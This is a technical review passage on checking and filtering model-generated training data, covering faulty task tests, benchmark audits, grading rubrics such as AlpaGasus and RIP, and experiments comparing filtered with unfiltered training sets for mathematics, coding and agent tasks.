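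A test can run without errors and still give the wrong result. Human experts therefore judged 160 attempts, ten from each type of software, and agreed with the tests on 82.5% of them. The tests rejected 17 of the 117 attempts that the experts considered successful and accepted 11 of the 43 that they considered failures. For tasks involving the operating system, the tests rejected four out of ten successful attempts. That rate is very uncertain because there were only ten attempts per type, but an overall error rate of about one in six is a serious problem when test results are used as a reward.

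Lv and colleagues also gave 300 tasks to models of different ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about half and a small Qwen model about 13%. They conclude that many tasks are solvable and that faulty tests aren't the main reason for failure. The gap between the models supports this, because both would fail a test that rejected everything, but it doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the remaining tasks.

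The tasks were still useful for training. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 41.8% to 68.7%. Some of this gain came from changes to the training method, since removing one change lowered the final score by 5 points and removing another lowered it by 6.5.

### Faults found during training

Training an agent involves far more attempts than any earlier check, and these attempts expose faults that the checks missed. Zarov, Course and colleagues (*Avalon-M1*, 2026) trained teams of agents in 147 environments, each a collection of related tasks with its own software. They wrote many of the environments and took others from public releases, including *Endless Terminals*. They audited the environments before training, then examined records of between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days during training.

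A program looked for warning signs such as crashes or many attempts with the same score. The researchers then confirmed each problem in the original logs. By the end of training, they had made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments.

Thirty-four environments needed fixes for wrong grading or broken tasks. The causes included swapped inputs, wrong units, wrong reference answers and tasks that no agent could pass. Most of the categories of fix concern other problems, such as leaked answers, crashes or agents interfering with each other's files. Audits also find tests that reward wrong solutions, which is a different fault from a broken or unclear task.

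Zarov and colleagues had trouble with nearly all of the public environments. Some problems in R2E-Gym, a set of programming tasks based on real software projects, had empty statements, so the agent had no instruction to follow. In TMax-15K, a set of terminal tasks, 982 tasks lacked the reference programs they needed, which is about 6.5% if the set has 15,000 tasks, as its name suggests. A simple check for empty text and missing files could have found both faults before release.

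False failures are particularly harmful. A developer can repeat or ignore a crashed session, but when a faulty test returns a score of zero, the student trains on it as a real failure. Zarov and colleagues point out that these false zeros often depend on what the agent did, so they bias training rather than just adding noise. Stricter checks can cause the same problem. In 23 environments, the researchers had to correct either checks that blocked honest work or output limits and graders that hid results.

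Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found mismatches between instructions and reference solutions in SWE-smith, a dataset made by planting bugs in real software and having a model write the bug reports. Each reference solution therefore just undoes the planted bug. Rajan ran 873 accepted solutions from SWE-smith's training data alongside the reference solutions, and in 15 cases the accepted solution followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. The audit looked for wrong solutions that had passed the tests, so there could be more such mismatches among the solutions the tests rejected.

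In a separate experiment, Rajan had a model write tests meant to accept a correct fix and reject a particular wrong one. Of these tests, 61.9% failed on the correct fix. They were probably harder to write than ordinary tests because each had to distinguish two similar programs. Even so, the result supports running every generated test on a reference solution before using it as a reward.

### Tasks taken from human work

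People also write instructions, solutions and tests that don't match. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from problems that users reported on GitHub and the fixes that developers made. Users often report a bug before anyone knows how to fix it, so the test can depend on details of the fix that aren't in the report, such as the exact wording of an error message.

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured the coding ability of the best models. According to Rajan's summary, OpenAI's audit found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because broken tasks are concentrated among those that look hard. OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

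Maintainers have repaired some of these benchmarks. Rajan reports that the maintainers found problems in about 30% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and fixed them for version 2.1. For the second version of SWE-bench Pro, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes on each of the 480.

The results show that tasks written by people also need to be run, and their instructions and tests read together. The rates don't show whether people or models write sounder tasks, because auditors define "broken" differently and the benchmarks had already gone through selection before the audits, whereas the 38% first-time success rate in *FACET* is for tasks straight from the generator.

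## Scoring rubrics: what the scores measure, and what selecting by them does

Many instructions have no final answer that a program can compare and no result that it can test. If someone wants a polite email turning down an invitation, thousands of different replies would do. For instructions like this, developers often have a model grade each example against a scoring rubric, which is a written list of criteria. They then choose a cut-off and keep whatever reaches it:

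$$S = \{x \in V : G(x) \ge \tau\}$$

Here *V* is the full dataset, *G*(*x*) is the grade of example *x*, *τ* is the cut-off, and *S* is the set of examples that remain. This filter works with any kind of grade, and many rubrics measure something other than whether the instruction can be carried out.

### From one score to several criteria

The simplest rubric has a single criterion. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each response in Alpaca from 0 to 5. Alpaca is a dataset of 52,002 examples that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 seed tasks. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. ChatGPT had to give each score before explaining it, so it couldn't use the explanation to work out the score. The scores came in steps of half a point, and about 30,000 examples scored exactly 4, so lowering the threshold by one step would have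 added more than half the dataset.

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) uses a five-point scale for a different kind of data. One model writes an instruction that each passage from a set of web pages could answer. A second model, trained on a small set of seed examples, rates each pair. The researchers train an improved model on the best pairs and use it to rate all of them again. According to *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), the final dataset contained only pairs that scored 5. A low score can mean that the instruction doesn't fit the passage, or that the passage would be a poor answer to any instruction.

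*Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) describes Deita, a 2023 method that scores an example's complexity separately from its quality. Deita's developers had ChatGPT rate examples on both properties and trained smaller models to imitate those ratings. The method ranks examples by the two scores and adds them to the training set one by one, choosing examples that differ from those already selected.

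Other rubrics break the grade into more parts. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct answer seven yes-or-no questions about each generated instruction, with one point for every "yes". They discarded instructions with fewer than three points.

*SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) graded mathematics problems on five criteria, each rated perfect, acceptable or bad. One bad rating made the overall verdict bad. A perfect verdict required perfect ratings for factual accuracy, solvability and at least two of the other three criteria. Two models judged each problem several times, and the researchers kept only problems with enough perfect verdicts and no bad ones.

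### One instruction under two rubrics

Here is an invented instruction: "Our clinic has five nurses, and each can work at most 40 hours a week. Design an imaginative weekly rota that keeps two nurses on duty at all times, and explain how it prevents burnout." Keeping two nurses on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 336 hours of work, but five nurses can supply only 200. The table shows how a careful grader might score this instruction under the last two rubrics.

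| Rubric | Criterion | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Specific output | Yes |
| | Knowledge of a particular domain | Yes |
| | Several components or levels of reasoning | Yes |
| | Active problem-solving | Yes |
| | Creativity | Yes |
| | Technical accuracy needed in the response | Yes |
| | Real-world application | Yes |
| | **Total** | **7 out of 7** |
| Liang and colleagues | Format | Perfect |
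| | Factual accuracy, including consistency | Bad |
| | Match with the intended difficulty | Acceptable |
| | Coverage of the intended concepts | Perfect |
| | Solvability | Bad |
| | **Verdict** | **Bad** |

None of the seven yes-or-no criteria covers whether an instruction's conditions are complete or compatible, so an impossible instruction can get full marks. Under the single criterion of *AlpaGasus*, the score would depend on the response. A response that gives a neat rota but doesn't mention that some nights are uncovered might score 4.5 if the grader didn't add up the hours.

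Zhu and colleagues chose a cut-off of three because they considered three of the criteria (a specific output, problem-solving and technical accuracy) fundamental and found that instructions failing these tended to be unclear. But the cut-off applies to the total score, so an instruction that fails all three of these criteria can still pass with four points from the others. They describe this setting as deliberately tolerant.

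The cut-off removed very few of the generated instructions. Less than 1% scored below three, and 84% scored six or seven. This isn't surprising, since the example instructions given to the generator all had full marks. The scores mattered more at the next step, where Zhu and colleagues grouped the instructions by topic and took the highest-scoring ones in each group. A question about the area of a right triangle with legs 3 and 4 would get only three or four points, so something like the rota example would be selected instead.

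### What a strict rubric rejects

The rubric in *SwS* includes solvability and is far stricter, removing 78% of the problems that reached it. Some of those problems may have been sound, because a problem could also fail for being too easy, leaving out an intended concept or using the wrong markup tags.

Liang and colleagues give three examples of rejected problems. The first asks for the number of ways to paint ten houses in three colours if neighbouring houses must differ and one end house is red. It is long-winded but has a clear answer of 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, because each of the other nine houses has two possible colours. The second, about light knocking electrons out of a metal, is also solvable, but the researchers object to its physics.

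The third describes a triangle *ABC* with angles of 60° at *A* and 90° at *B*, where *AB* is 4 and *BC* is 7, and asks for the remaining angle and the area. Liang and colleagues count it as low quality because it has two questions. It also contains a contradiction that they don't mention. Given the angles and *AB*, *BC* must be 4√3, or about 6.93. A solver who multiplies the two given sides and halves the result gets an area of 14, but one who uses the angles and *AB* gets about 13.86.

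So one of the three is flawed, and the stated reason for rejecting it is unrelated to the flaw. Dropping all three may still be sensible for training with a single reference answer, but rejection rates under such a rubric are not error rates.

One bad verdict is enough for rejection, so false rejections add up as the number of judgments grows, just as they do when a question has to pass several checks.

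The choice of judge also matters. In the standard procedure, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the problems and was one of the two judges. In a variant, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote and judged its own problems and gave many more favourable verdicts than the standard judges did. Liang and colleagues attribute this to models' preference for their own work. Another possible reason is that the problems were simpler and cleaner. After its initial training, the model answered nearly half of them correctly on every attempt.

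### Judging an instruction by its worst answer

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P.*, grade instructions without a written rubric. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), looks at the answers instead. The student model writes up to 64 answers to an instruction, and a reward model, or a language model acting as a judge, scores each one. RIP then uses three measurements:

- the score of the worst answer, which must be above a minimum
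- the length of the worst answer, which must also be above a minimum
- the gap between the best and worst scores, which must be below a maximum

The reasoning is that an unclear instruction forces the model to guess. "Make it shorter and send it to them" could refer to an email or a speech. Some guesses will happen to look right and others will be completely wrong, so the scores vary widely and the worst answer is very poor. If the instruction is clear, even the worst answer is usually reasonable.

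The worst answer's score depends on both the average quality of the answers and their spread, so it can distinguish instructions that have the same average. Suppose the answers to a clear instruction and an unclear one both average 6 out of 10, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the worst of 64 answers is on average about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. The worst scores are then about 4.8 for the clear instruction and 2.5 for the unclear one, and the gaps between best and worst are about 2.3 and 7.0.

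But difficulty has the same effect as ambiguity. If a model answers a sound mathematics question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 64 attempts is 96%. A reward model that recognises the mistake will give that answer a low score, and RIP may drop the question. RIP can also keep a flawed question, such as the triangle question with the missing angle, if nearly every attempt makes the same assumption and even the worst answer looks fine.

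Yu, Yuan and colleagues tested RIP on about 190,000 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, including nonsensical text and messages with no clear question. They chose the cut-offs by training models with different values and comparing their performance. They trained each model to prefer the best answer to each remaining request over the worst.

Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct scored 9.4 percentage points higher when trained on filtered requests than on unfiltered ones on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model compares answers to everyday requests. Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct rose from 67.5 to 82.9 on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, but that gain is over the model before training, so it includes the benefit of the training as well as the filter.

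RIP also works on generated instructions. The researchers gave Llama eight filtered requests at a time as examples, had it write new ones, and filtered those with the same cut-offs. The 8B model trained on these generated requests scored 60.2 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.8 for the model trained on filtered human requests. It scored lower on Arena-Hard (42.1 compared with 43.1) and on a third test (42.5 compared with 45.6). In these tests, generated requests were about as good as human ones, but not clearly better.

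RIP's success has two possible explanations. The filter removes ambiguous and low-quality requests, according to an analysis with GPT-4. It also removes requests with a terrible worst answer, which leaves pairs in which both answers are decent. Yu, Yuan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such pairs made better training data. A developer who planned to use only the best answer, as in supervised fine-tuning, might therefore gain less from the filter.

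### One cut-off for every topic

Applying the same cut-off to the whole dataset assumes that a score means the same thing for every kind of instruction. This can fail with RIP's minimum answer length. The correct answer to "What is 17 times 23?" is three digits long, so even 64 perfect answers could fall below the minimum, while answers to a request for travel advice would easily reach it. A small mistake also ruins a program but not a holiday itinerary, so the worst answers to coding requests will often score lower.

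This happened to some extent in *AlpaGasus*. The filter kept 85 of the 718 Alpaca examples that mentioned programming languages. If it had kept them at the same rate as the rest of the dataset, 127 would have remained. On 22 of 29 skills, the resulting model was at least as good as one trained on all the data, but it had no advantage on the other seven, which included coding. Chen and colleagues attribute the coding result to the loss of coding examples, though 127 would still have been very few.

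Newer methods usually set the number of examples for each topic separately. Zhu and colleagues take the best instructions from each topic, and Liang and colleagues give more problems to the areas of mathematics where the student fails most often. Mirza and colleagues sort examples into seven types, such as coding and factual questions, and fix the share of each. Within each type, they group similar examples into clusters and take the highest-scoring example from each, skipping clusters whose best example is still poor.

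### The early selection experiments

*AlpaGasus* became well known because its model did better with less than a fifth of the data. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 selected examples and on all 52,002. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the models trained on the selected examples on all four test sets. Three people also compared answers to 160 questions. They preferred those produced after training on the selected data 63 times and those produced after training on the full data 33 times, with 64 ties. For the 7B model, training took 14 minutes instead of 80.

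The researchers also trained models on 9,000 randomly chosen examples. This comparison is needed to rule out dataset size as the reason the smaller dataset won. GPT-4 clearly preferred the models trained on selected data. The results on standard benchmarks were much closer, as the percentages for the 7B model show.

| Benchmark | 9,000 random | 9,229 selected | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
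| DROP (reading comprehension) | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 |

On HumanEval, the difference between random and selected data is one problem out of 164. On MMLU, the full dataset was best, and selection recovered only about half of the loss from training on fewer examples. The 13B model showed the same pattern. Selection therefore seems to have improved the style or helpfulness of the answers more than the model's knowledge and reasoning.

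Another experiment makes it less likely that the gain came from removing errors. With a cut-off of 4 instead of 4.5, the filter dropped only the worst quarter of the data. If those examples had caused most of the harm, removing them should have helped a lot, but the resulting model beat the one trained on everything on two of the four test sets and showed no advantage on the other two. Most of the improvement came from also discarding the 30,000 examples that scored 4, which ChatGPT had considered fairly accurate.

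A model trained on all 9,000 selected examples did better than models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of them, but about 6,000 were enough to match a model trained on the full dataset they were selected from.

*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* reports that selection was critical to the gains from instruction backtranslation, especially as the amount of instruction data grew. One possible reason is that the set of seed examples is fixed, so it makes up less of the training data as generated pairs are added, which makes filtering more important. For example, if there are 3,000 sound seed examples and half of the generated pairs are mismatched, then 25% of the training data is mismatched with 3,000 generated pairs and almost 50% with 300,000.

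Both experiments date from 2023 and used model-generated or web text with many poor examples. The idea that a selected subset can beat the full dataset has held up, and better than the idea that a simple quality score is a good way to find that subset.

### Random selection as a rival

Later researchers compared scoring methods with random selection on larger and more varied collections. According to Mirza and colleagues, a 2025 study by Diddee and Ippolito found that many sophisticated methods barely beat random selection under realistic conditions. Mirza and colleagues also cite 2024 work in which choosing the examples with the longest responses beat more complex methods. Yu, Yuan and colleagues tested six other filters alongside RIP and found that those six brought only marginal improvements.

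Mirza and colleagues compared several selection methods on a pool of about 707,000 examples from eight sources. They selected 100,000 examples with each method, trained five models of different sizes on each selection, and tested them on 13 benchmarks. Their full method, which scores different types of task separately and gives each type a fixed share of the selection, had the highest average score, ahead of random selection, Deita, choosing the longest responses, and training on the whole pool. With Mistral-7B, one of the five models, 50,000 examples were enough to do better than the whole pool.

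The advantage disappeared when the pool was unbalanced, with 366,000 examples mainly from two of the seven types. When each method selected 25,000 examples from this pool, random selection scored slightly higher than the others, but not significantly. Deita made the imbalance worse. The full method corrected it, but the model didn't improve. Even with the original pool, the full method only matched random selection on MT-Bench, a test of conversations graded by a model.

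Random selection is hard to beat for two reasons. It roughly preserves the mix of topics, whereas choosing the top scores can fill the training set with similar examples. It also loses little if the pool is mostly sound. If 10% of a large pool is flawed, 100,000 random examples contain about 90,000 sound ones, so even a perfect filter could add only 10,000 more at the same size. Selecting by score helps more when most of the pool is flawed, or when the score also identifies which sound examples are especially useful.

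A developer who tests a scoring rubric should compare its selection with a random one of the same size and, ideally, the same mix of topics. Some of the best-known results don't include this comparison. Liang and colleagues report that generated problems raised their 7B model's scores by an average of 10 percentage points more than further training on the original problems did. Their procedure also targeted the model's weaknesses and checked the answers for agreement, so the result is evidence for the whole procedure but not for the rubric in particular.

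### Length, complexity and the answer's share of the score

Long examples tend to score well under many rubrics. Mirza and colleagues found that Deita's complexity score strongly favours long texts. Examples in Zhu and colleagues' dataset average 802 tokens per turn, compared with 74 for Alpaca. The researchers take this as a sign of complexity, but it could equally come from padding. RIP selects for length directly by requiring the worst answer to be long enough.

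Rewarding complexity can also favour overloaded instructions. One of the scores that Mirza and colleagues use for writing tasks counts the constraints in an instruction and checks how many of them the response meets:

$$q = n_{\text{met}} \times \frac{n_{\text{met}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

The first factor gives extra credit for meeting more constraints. If an instruction has six compatible constraints and the response meets them all, the score is 6. Another instruction has eight constraints, but two of them contradict each other, so no response can meet more than seven. A response that meets seven scores 7 × 7/8, or about 6.1, so the contradictory instruction ranks higher.

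Mirza and colleagues also multiply the quality score by an estimate of difficulty, based on how often 18 models failed similar tasks. A flawed task can look difficult for the reasons discussed earlier. When collecting the data for this estimate, they removed tasks that every model had failed, because these probably contained errors. This removes only the most obvious cases, since a flawed task stays in if even one model happens to match its wrong answer key.

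A complexity score is less risky when the instructions are already known to be sound. *CogAtom* (Chen, He et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to grade existing mathematics problems three times on a five-point scale for depth of reasoning, and kept those that averaged at least 3. These problems came from school exams and established datasets, and served only as raw material for new ones. *CogAtom* then checked the new problems separately for consistency, solvability, difficulty and coverage of the intended concepts. Averaging three grades reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct any consistent bias in GPT-4o's grading.

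Many scores also depend heavily on the answer. In the Self-Instruct sample, a perfect grader of whole examples would have dropped 46 of every 100, although only eight of those had an invalid task. The developer could have kept many of the other 38 by having a better model rewrite the answers.

Grading instructions and answers separately lets a developer discard unclear instructions and replace poor answers. In *Kun* (2024), a Chinese project based on instruction backtranslation, annotators judged whether each instruction was clear, feasible and practical, and separately rated the output as excellent, pass or fail. Three people checked each of 3,000 pairs, drawn from three sources. Output quality varied more noticeably between sources than instruction quality did.

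A grader may also fail to notice that a polished answer is wrong. Mirza and colleagues score programming answers by having a model review the code without running it. They tested this score on about 1,000 solutions whose correctness was known, and the model's judgment was right 70% of the time. Running the code would be more reliable wherever tests are available.

### Rubrics generated along with the task

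The rubrics discussed so far are used to choose training examples. A generator can also write a rubric for a particular task, which a judge then uses to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. This rubric replaces a reference answer and can be wrong in similar ways. It can contradict the instruction, for example by listing eight facts that must appear in a two-sentence summary. It can also add requirements that are not in the instruction.

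*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* combines such rubrics with deliberately incomplete instructions. A model first plans how someone would carry out a task and invents the tools for it. It then rewrites the task as a short request and moves important details into a private description. In one example, the request is to fix an online checkout that keeps returning errors, and the private details are that a new version of the software has just gone live and the system has run out of memory. A second model plays the user and reveals these details only if the agent asks.

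A solvability judge that read only the request would probably reject it for missing information, but the task is sound as long as the agent can ask questions. The missing details would be a flaw if a developer used the same request for supervised fine-tuning with an answer that guessed the cause.

The rubric for each task lists subgoals, questions that the agent should ask the user, and forbidden actions. A judge model uses it to calculate the reward:

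$$R = F \times \frac{N + Q}{2}$$

*N* is the share of subgoals the agent completes, and *Q* is the share of the required questions it asks. *F* is 0 if the agent does anything forbidden and 1 otherwise. An agent that completes three of four subgoals and asks one of two required questions gets 0.625. If it also restarts a server against the rules, it gets 0. An agent that asks all the required questions but completes none of the subgoals gets 0.5.

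The researchers collected several attempts by strong models and had a model extract the subgoals and questions from these, using the original plan as a guide. They didn't want a model to make up the subgoals, because the plan might not match what happens when an agent carries out the task. They removed tasks in which the attempts left too many planned steps undone. The final dataset has 15,096 tasks, each of which took about 25,000 tokens on average to produce.

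When subgoals come from real attempts, that is good evidence that an agent can achieve them, but weaker evidence that they are necessary. If the strong models always check the logs before looking at the database, the rubric may require this even of an agent that finds the fault without it. The forbidden actions come from the planning stage, so they aren't checked against real attempts. An agent can't know that restarting the server is forbidden if nothing in the request, the tools or the user's replies indicates it.

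Unstated criteria can do more damage than impossible ones. If a rubric has four achievable subgoals and one impossible one, every attempt misses the impossible subgoal, so it doesn't favor any of them. It shrinks all the subgoal scores by the same factor, and most of that effect disappears when training compares attempts with each other and divides by the standard deviation of their scores. But some attempts will meet an unstated criterion by luck, and training then reinforces whatever those attempts did, although the instruction gave no reason to do it.

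Some of the earlier checks can catch rubric criteria that are unrelated to the question. In *Autodata*, Kulikov and colleagues kept a question only if a strong solver averaged at least 65% under the generated rubric. If four of ten equally weighted criteria were unrelated and the solver met none of them, it could score at most 60%, and the procedure would reject the question. With two such criteria, the solver could still score 80%, and the question would pass. To find the criteria this check misses, a developer can have a judge identify the part of the instruction that each criterion follows from. This is easier after several agents have attempted the task, as in the inspections that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes, because the developer can see which criteria good attempts keep missing.

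## Training on filtered and unfiltered sets: quantity against quality

The most direct test of a filter is to train one student model on the instructions it keeps and another on unfiltered instructions, then compare the two. The result depends on what the researchers hold fixed.

Suppose a developer has generated 10,000 instructions and a filter keeps 6,000. Comparing these 6,000 with all 10,000 shows whether the gain in quality makes up for the smaller dataset. This is the comparison that matters if the developer can't generate any more. Comparing the 6,000 with a random 6,000 from the original set only shows whether the filter chooses better than chance, which it can easily do and still produce a worse student than the full set would. This second comparison matters if generating instructions takes little compute and training on them takes a lot, because the developer can then generate more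 to replace the discarded ones.

Two studies from the summer of 2025 compared filtered training sets with the full unfiltered set and with unfiltered sets of equal size, and they got different results. In *FLAMES*, the student model did best with all the problems, and the filters made no clear difference at equal size. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, the student model did better with filtered instructions in both comparisons.

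### Copying solutions to 150,000 problems

Seegmiller and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to write 150,000 mathematics problems by adding reasoning steps to existing ones, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write three solutions to each. They selected problems and solutions in six ways. They then trained a student model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, on each full set and on 45,000 examples from it, using supervised fine-tuning with one solution per problem. The scores are average accuracies on GSM8K and MATH, in percent.

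| Selection | Problems kept | Score with all kept | Score with 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers match | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Solvability judge, then the solution a reward model prefers | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| Solvability judge, then the first solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| At least two answers match | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| No filter, first solution | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
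| No filter, majority answer where there is one | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

Scores rise with the number of problems. When the sets are the same size, their scores are within 0.7 points of each other. That difference could easily be chance, since the limited number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.6 points.

Training on 45,000 unfiltered problems gave a score of 69.6, and training on 150,000 gave 73.0, a gain of about 2 points for each doubling of the dataset. At that rate, 70,000 randomly chosen problems would give about 70.8, and 90,000 would give about 71.6. The filtered sets of those sizes gave 71.2 and 72.0, so the filters did little better than deleting problems at random.

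Training on problems whose solutions were mostly wrong also improved the student. The set in the last row combines the 90,000 problems that had a majority answer with another 60,000 on which all three solutions gave different answers. At most one of three different answers can be right, so at least two thirds of the solutions to those 60,000 problems should be wrong, or somewhat fewer if some answers differed only in how they were written. Adding these problems raised the score from 72.0 to 73.7.

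Part of this gain may come from longer training. The student made five passes through every set, so it processed 750,000 examples from the full set and 225,000 from the smallest. Training on the smallest set for about 17 passes would have separated the two effects, but Seegmiller and colleagues didn't test this.

Changing the model that wrote the solutions affected MATH accuracy more than any filter did at equal training-set size. With 50,000 problems, using a weaker DeepSeek model instead of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write the solutions lowered the student's MATH accuracy from 56.4% to 49.3%, but raised its GSM8K accuracy from 82.5% to 85.1%. Replacing the model that wrote the problems lowered MATH accuracy only to 54.9%.

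Seegmiller and colleagues also replaced the solutions in older public datasets. Training on MetaMathQA's 400,000 examples gave an average score of 45.2% on five tests, while training on its 150,000 distinct questions, with one new solution for each, gave 54.4%. A developer who distrusts a dataset's solutions may therefore gain more by having a better model rewrite them than by filtering.

### Earning rewards on 5,000 instructions

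Yu and colleagues used far fewer instructions and trained their student model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Qwen3-4B generated 5,000 questions with answer keys. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions. It made 40 passes through each set and attempted each question 16 times per pass.

The table gives its average accuracy on four tests: 500 MATH problems, the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 mathematics competitions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

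| Training set | Instructions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 36.1% |
| Unfiltered | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| Self-consistency | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| RIP | 2,419 | 56.2% |
| Answer-consistency | 2,926 | 57.2% |
| Answer-consistency, from a larger pool | 10,000 | 58.7% |

The last row isn't comparable with the 5,000 unfiltered instructions, because it also required generating more questions. If the filter accepted questions at the same rate as before, Qwen3-4B had to generate about 17,000.

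Yu and colleagues also trained the student on 893 instructions from each set. The student scored 50.9% with unfiltered instructions and 54.2% with instructions filtered by answer-consistency. It scored 53.1% and 52.7% with self-consistency and RIP, though two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which score belongs to which filter. The student did slightly better with 893 instructions that had passed answer-consistency than with 5,000 unfiltered ones.

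The size of these gains is uncertain because two of the tests are very short. AMC 2023 has 40 questions, so the rise in accuracy from 62.2% to 72.3% with answer-consistency is a difference of about four questions. This rise accounts for more than half of the increase in the overall average. But the direction of the effect looks reliable, because filtering also helped with a separate set of questions that Qwen3-4B had written without reasoning first. On that set, self-consistency raised the average from 49.5% to 53.6%, and RIP raised it to 54.5%.

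The unfiltered set contains all 2,926 instructions that passed answer-consistency. The student made 40 passes over either set, so with the unfiltered set it trained on everything in the filtered set plus 2,074 other instructions, yet it did 4.2 points worse. Those 2,074 instructions therefore did harm as a group, whereas the rejected problems in *FLAMES* helped as a group.

Filtering open-ended requests took more computation and produced a smaller gain. Yu and colleagues generated 32 requests from each of 5,000 prompts and kept the one whose worst answer scored highest. The training set stayed at 5,000 requests, but they had to generate 160,000 and score answers to them. The student's average on two tests of everyday requests rose only from 53.9 to 54.7. With requests from real users, RIP raised the average from 46.8 to 50.7. Yu and colleagues attribute this larger gain to human data being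 noisier.

### Why the results might differ

The two studies differ in training method, student model, filters, dataset size, number of passes and tests. Within each study, comparing sets of equal size separates the effect of selection from the effect of size, but neither study shows which of the other differences caused their opposite results.

The filters explain some of the difference in results. The solvability judge in *FLAMES* wrongly rejects many hard problems, while answer-consistency mainly targets wrong answer keys. But *FLAMES* also tested filters based on agreement among solutions, and these did not help at equal training-set size either. Training on problems where at least two of three answers matched gave a score of 69.1, against 69.6 without a filter. A similar agreement rule gained about 2 points in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, so the kind of filter can't fully explain the difference.

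The training method is a more promising explanation. In supervised fine-tuning, the student can still learn many correct steps from a solution with a wrong final answer, whereas in reinforcement learning, if the answer key is wrong, only wrong attempts earn a reward.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how much the answer keys matter in reinforcement learning. They took questions that Qwen3-4B had written without solving them and added keys from two different models. The student averaged 53.4% with keys from Qwen3-4B and 42.5% with keys from the weaker Qwen3-4B-Base. Applying self-consistency to the weaker model's answers raised the average only to 44.6%, and using that model's most common answers as keys gave 43.5%, so neither method made up for its frequent errors.

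Older evidence also suggests that supervised fine-tuning tolerates wrong solutions. In the 2024 project *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on solutions written by a much larger Llama model. They deliberately added solutions with wrong answers, and the student's accuracy barely fell when these made up as much as 20% of the data, provided that the dataset had at least 256,000 examples. In another test, they removed 6% to 12% of a set of 128,000 solutions using a judge or a reward model. The student scored between 43.0% and 43.8% with filtering and 43.6% without it. A manual check of 20 solutions suggested that about 60% of those flagged were incorrect.

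This tolerance has limits. The earlier experiment with gates for agent tasks yielded only a few hundred tasks, and supervised fine-tuning lost almost all of its benefit without the gate that compared the tests with model judges. Errors may matter more when there are few sound examples to outweigh them.

Dataset size could therefore contribute to the conflicting results, but only if errors do more harm in a small dataset. Adding instructions usually helps most when there are few of them, so from size alone, one would expect a larger benefit from quantity in *CoT-Self-Instruct*. Going from 893 to 5,000 unfiltered instructions gained only 2.1 points there.

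The number of passes could matter too. The student made 16 attempts at every question in each of 40 passes, writing 640 new solutions per question. A sound question can supply fresh material for much longer than a fixed solution that the student copies five times, which reduces the need for more questions. But if the answer key is wrong, the student has 640 chances to give a wrong answer that matches it. Neither study varied the number of passes. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same student with both methods on the same filtered and unfiltered sets, at several sizes and numbers of passes.

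### Choosing from more questions than one can use

Some developers have more instructions than they can use. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had sources with up to millions of human-written and generated questions each, too many to have a strong model answer them all. They therefore fixed the training set at 31,600 examples and compared ways of filling it, using supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

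The best filter for programming kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. For mathematics and science, the best filter kept the questions that a model answered at greatest length. Compared with random selection, these filters improved results by an average of 4% for mathematics and 6% for programming.

Both filters select for difficulty rather than solvability, so they may have kept some flawed questions. The gain shows that selecting questions can help in supervised fine-tuning, even though the filters in *FLAMES* did not.

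Filtering the answers was less useful. For mathematics, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers and trained students on all of them, on a random half, and on the same number of answers that had passed various checks. The students averaged 41.9% with all the answers, 41.6% with the random half and 40.0% with answers that a GPT model had verified. No filter clearly beat using all the answers in any of the three subjects. Using QwQ-32B instead of DeepSeek-R1 to write the answers did raise the average in the mathematics experiment, from 41.6% to 44.2%, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the better model on most of the tests.

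A developer who starts with millions of questions can be highly selective. Three million mathematics questions entered the filtering stage, and the final dataset has 850,000 mathematics examples. Each question has 16 answers, so those examples cover only about 53,000 different questions. Guha and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

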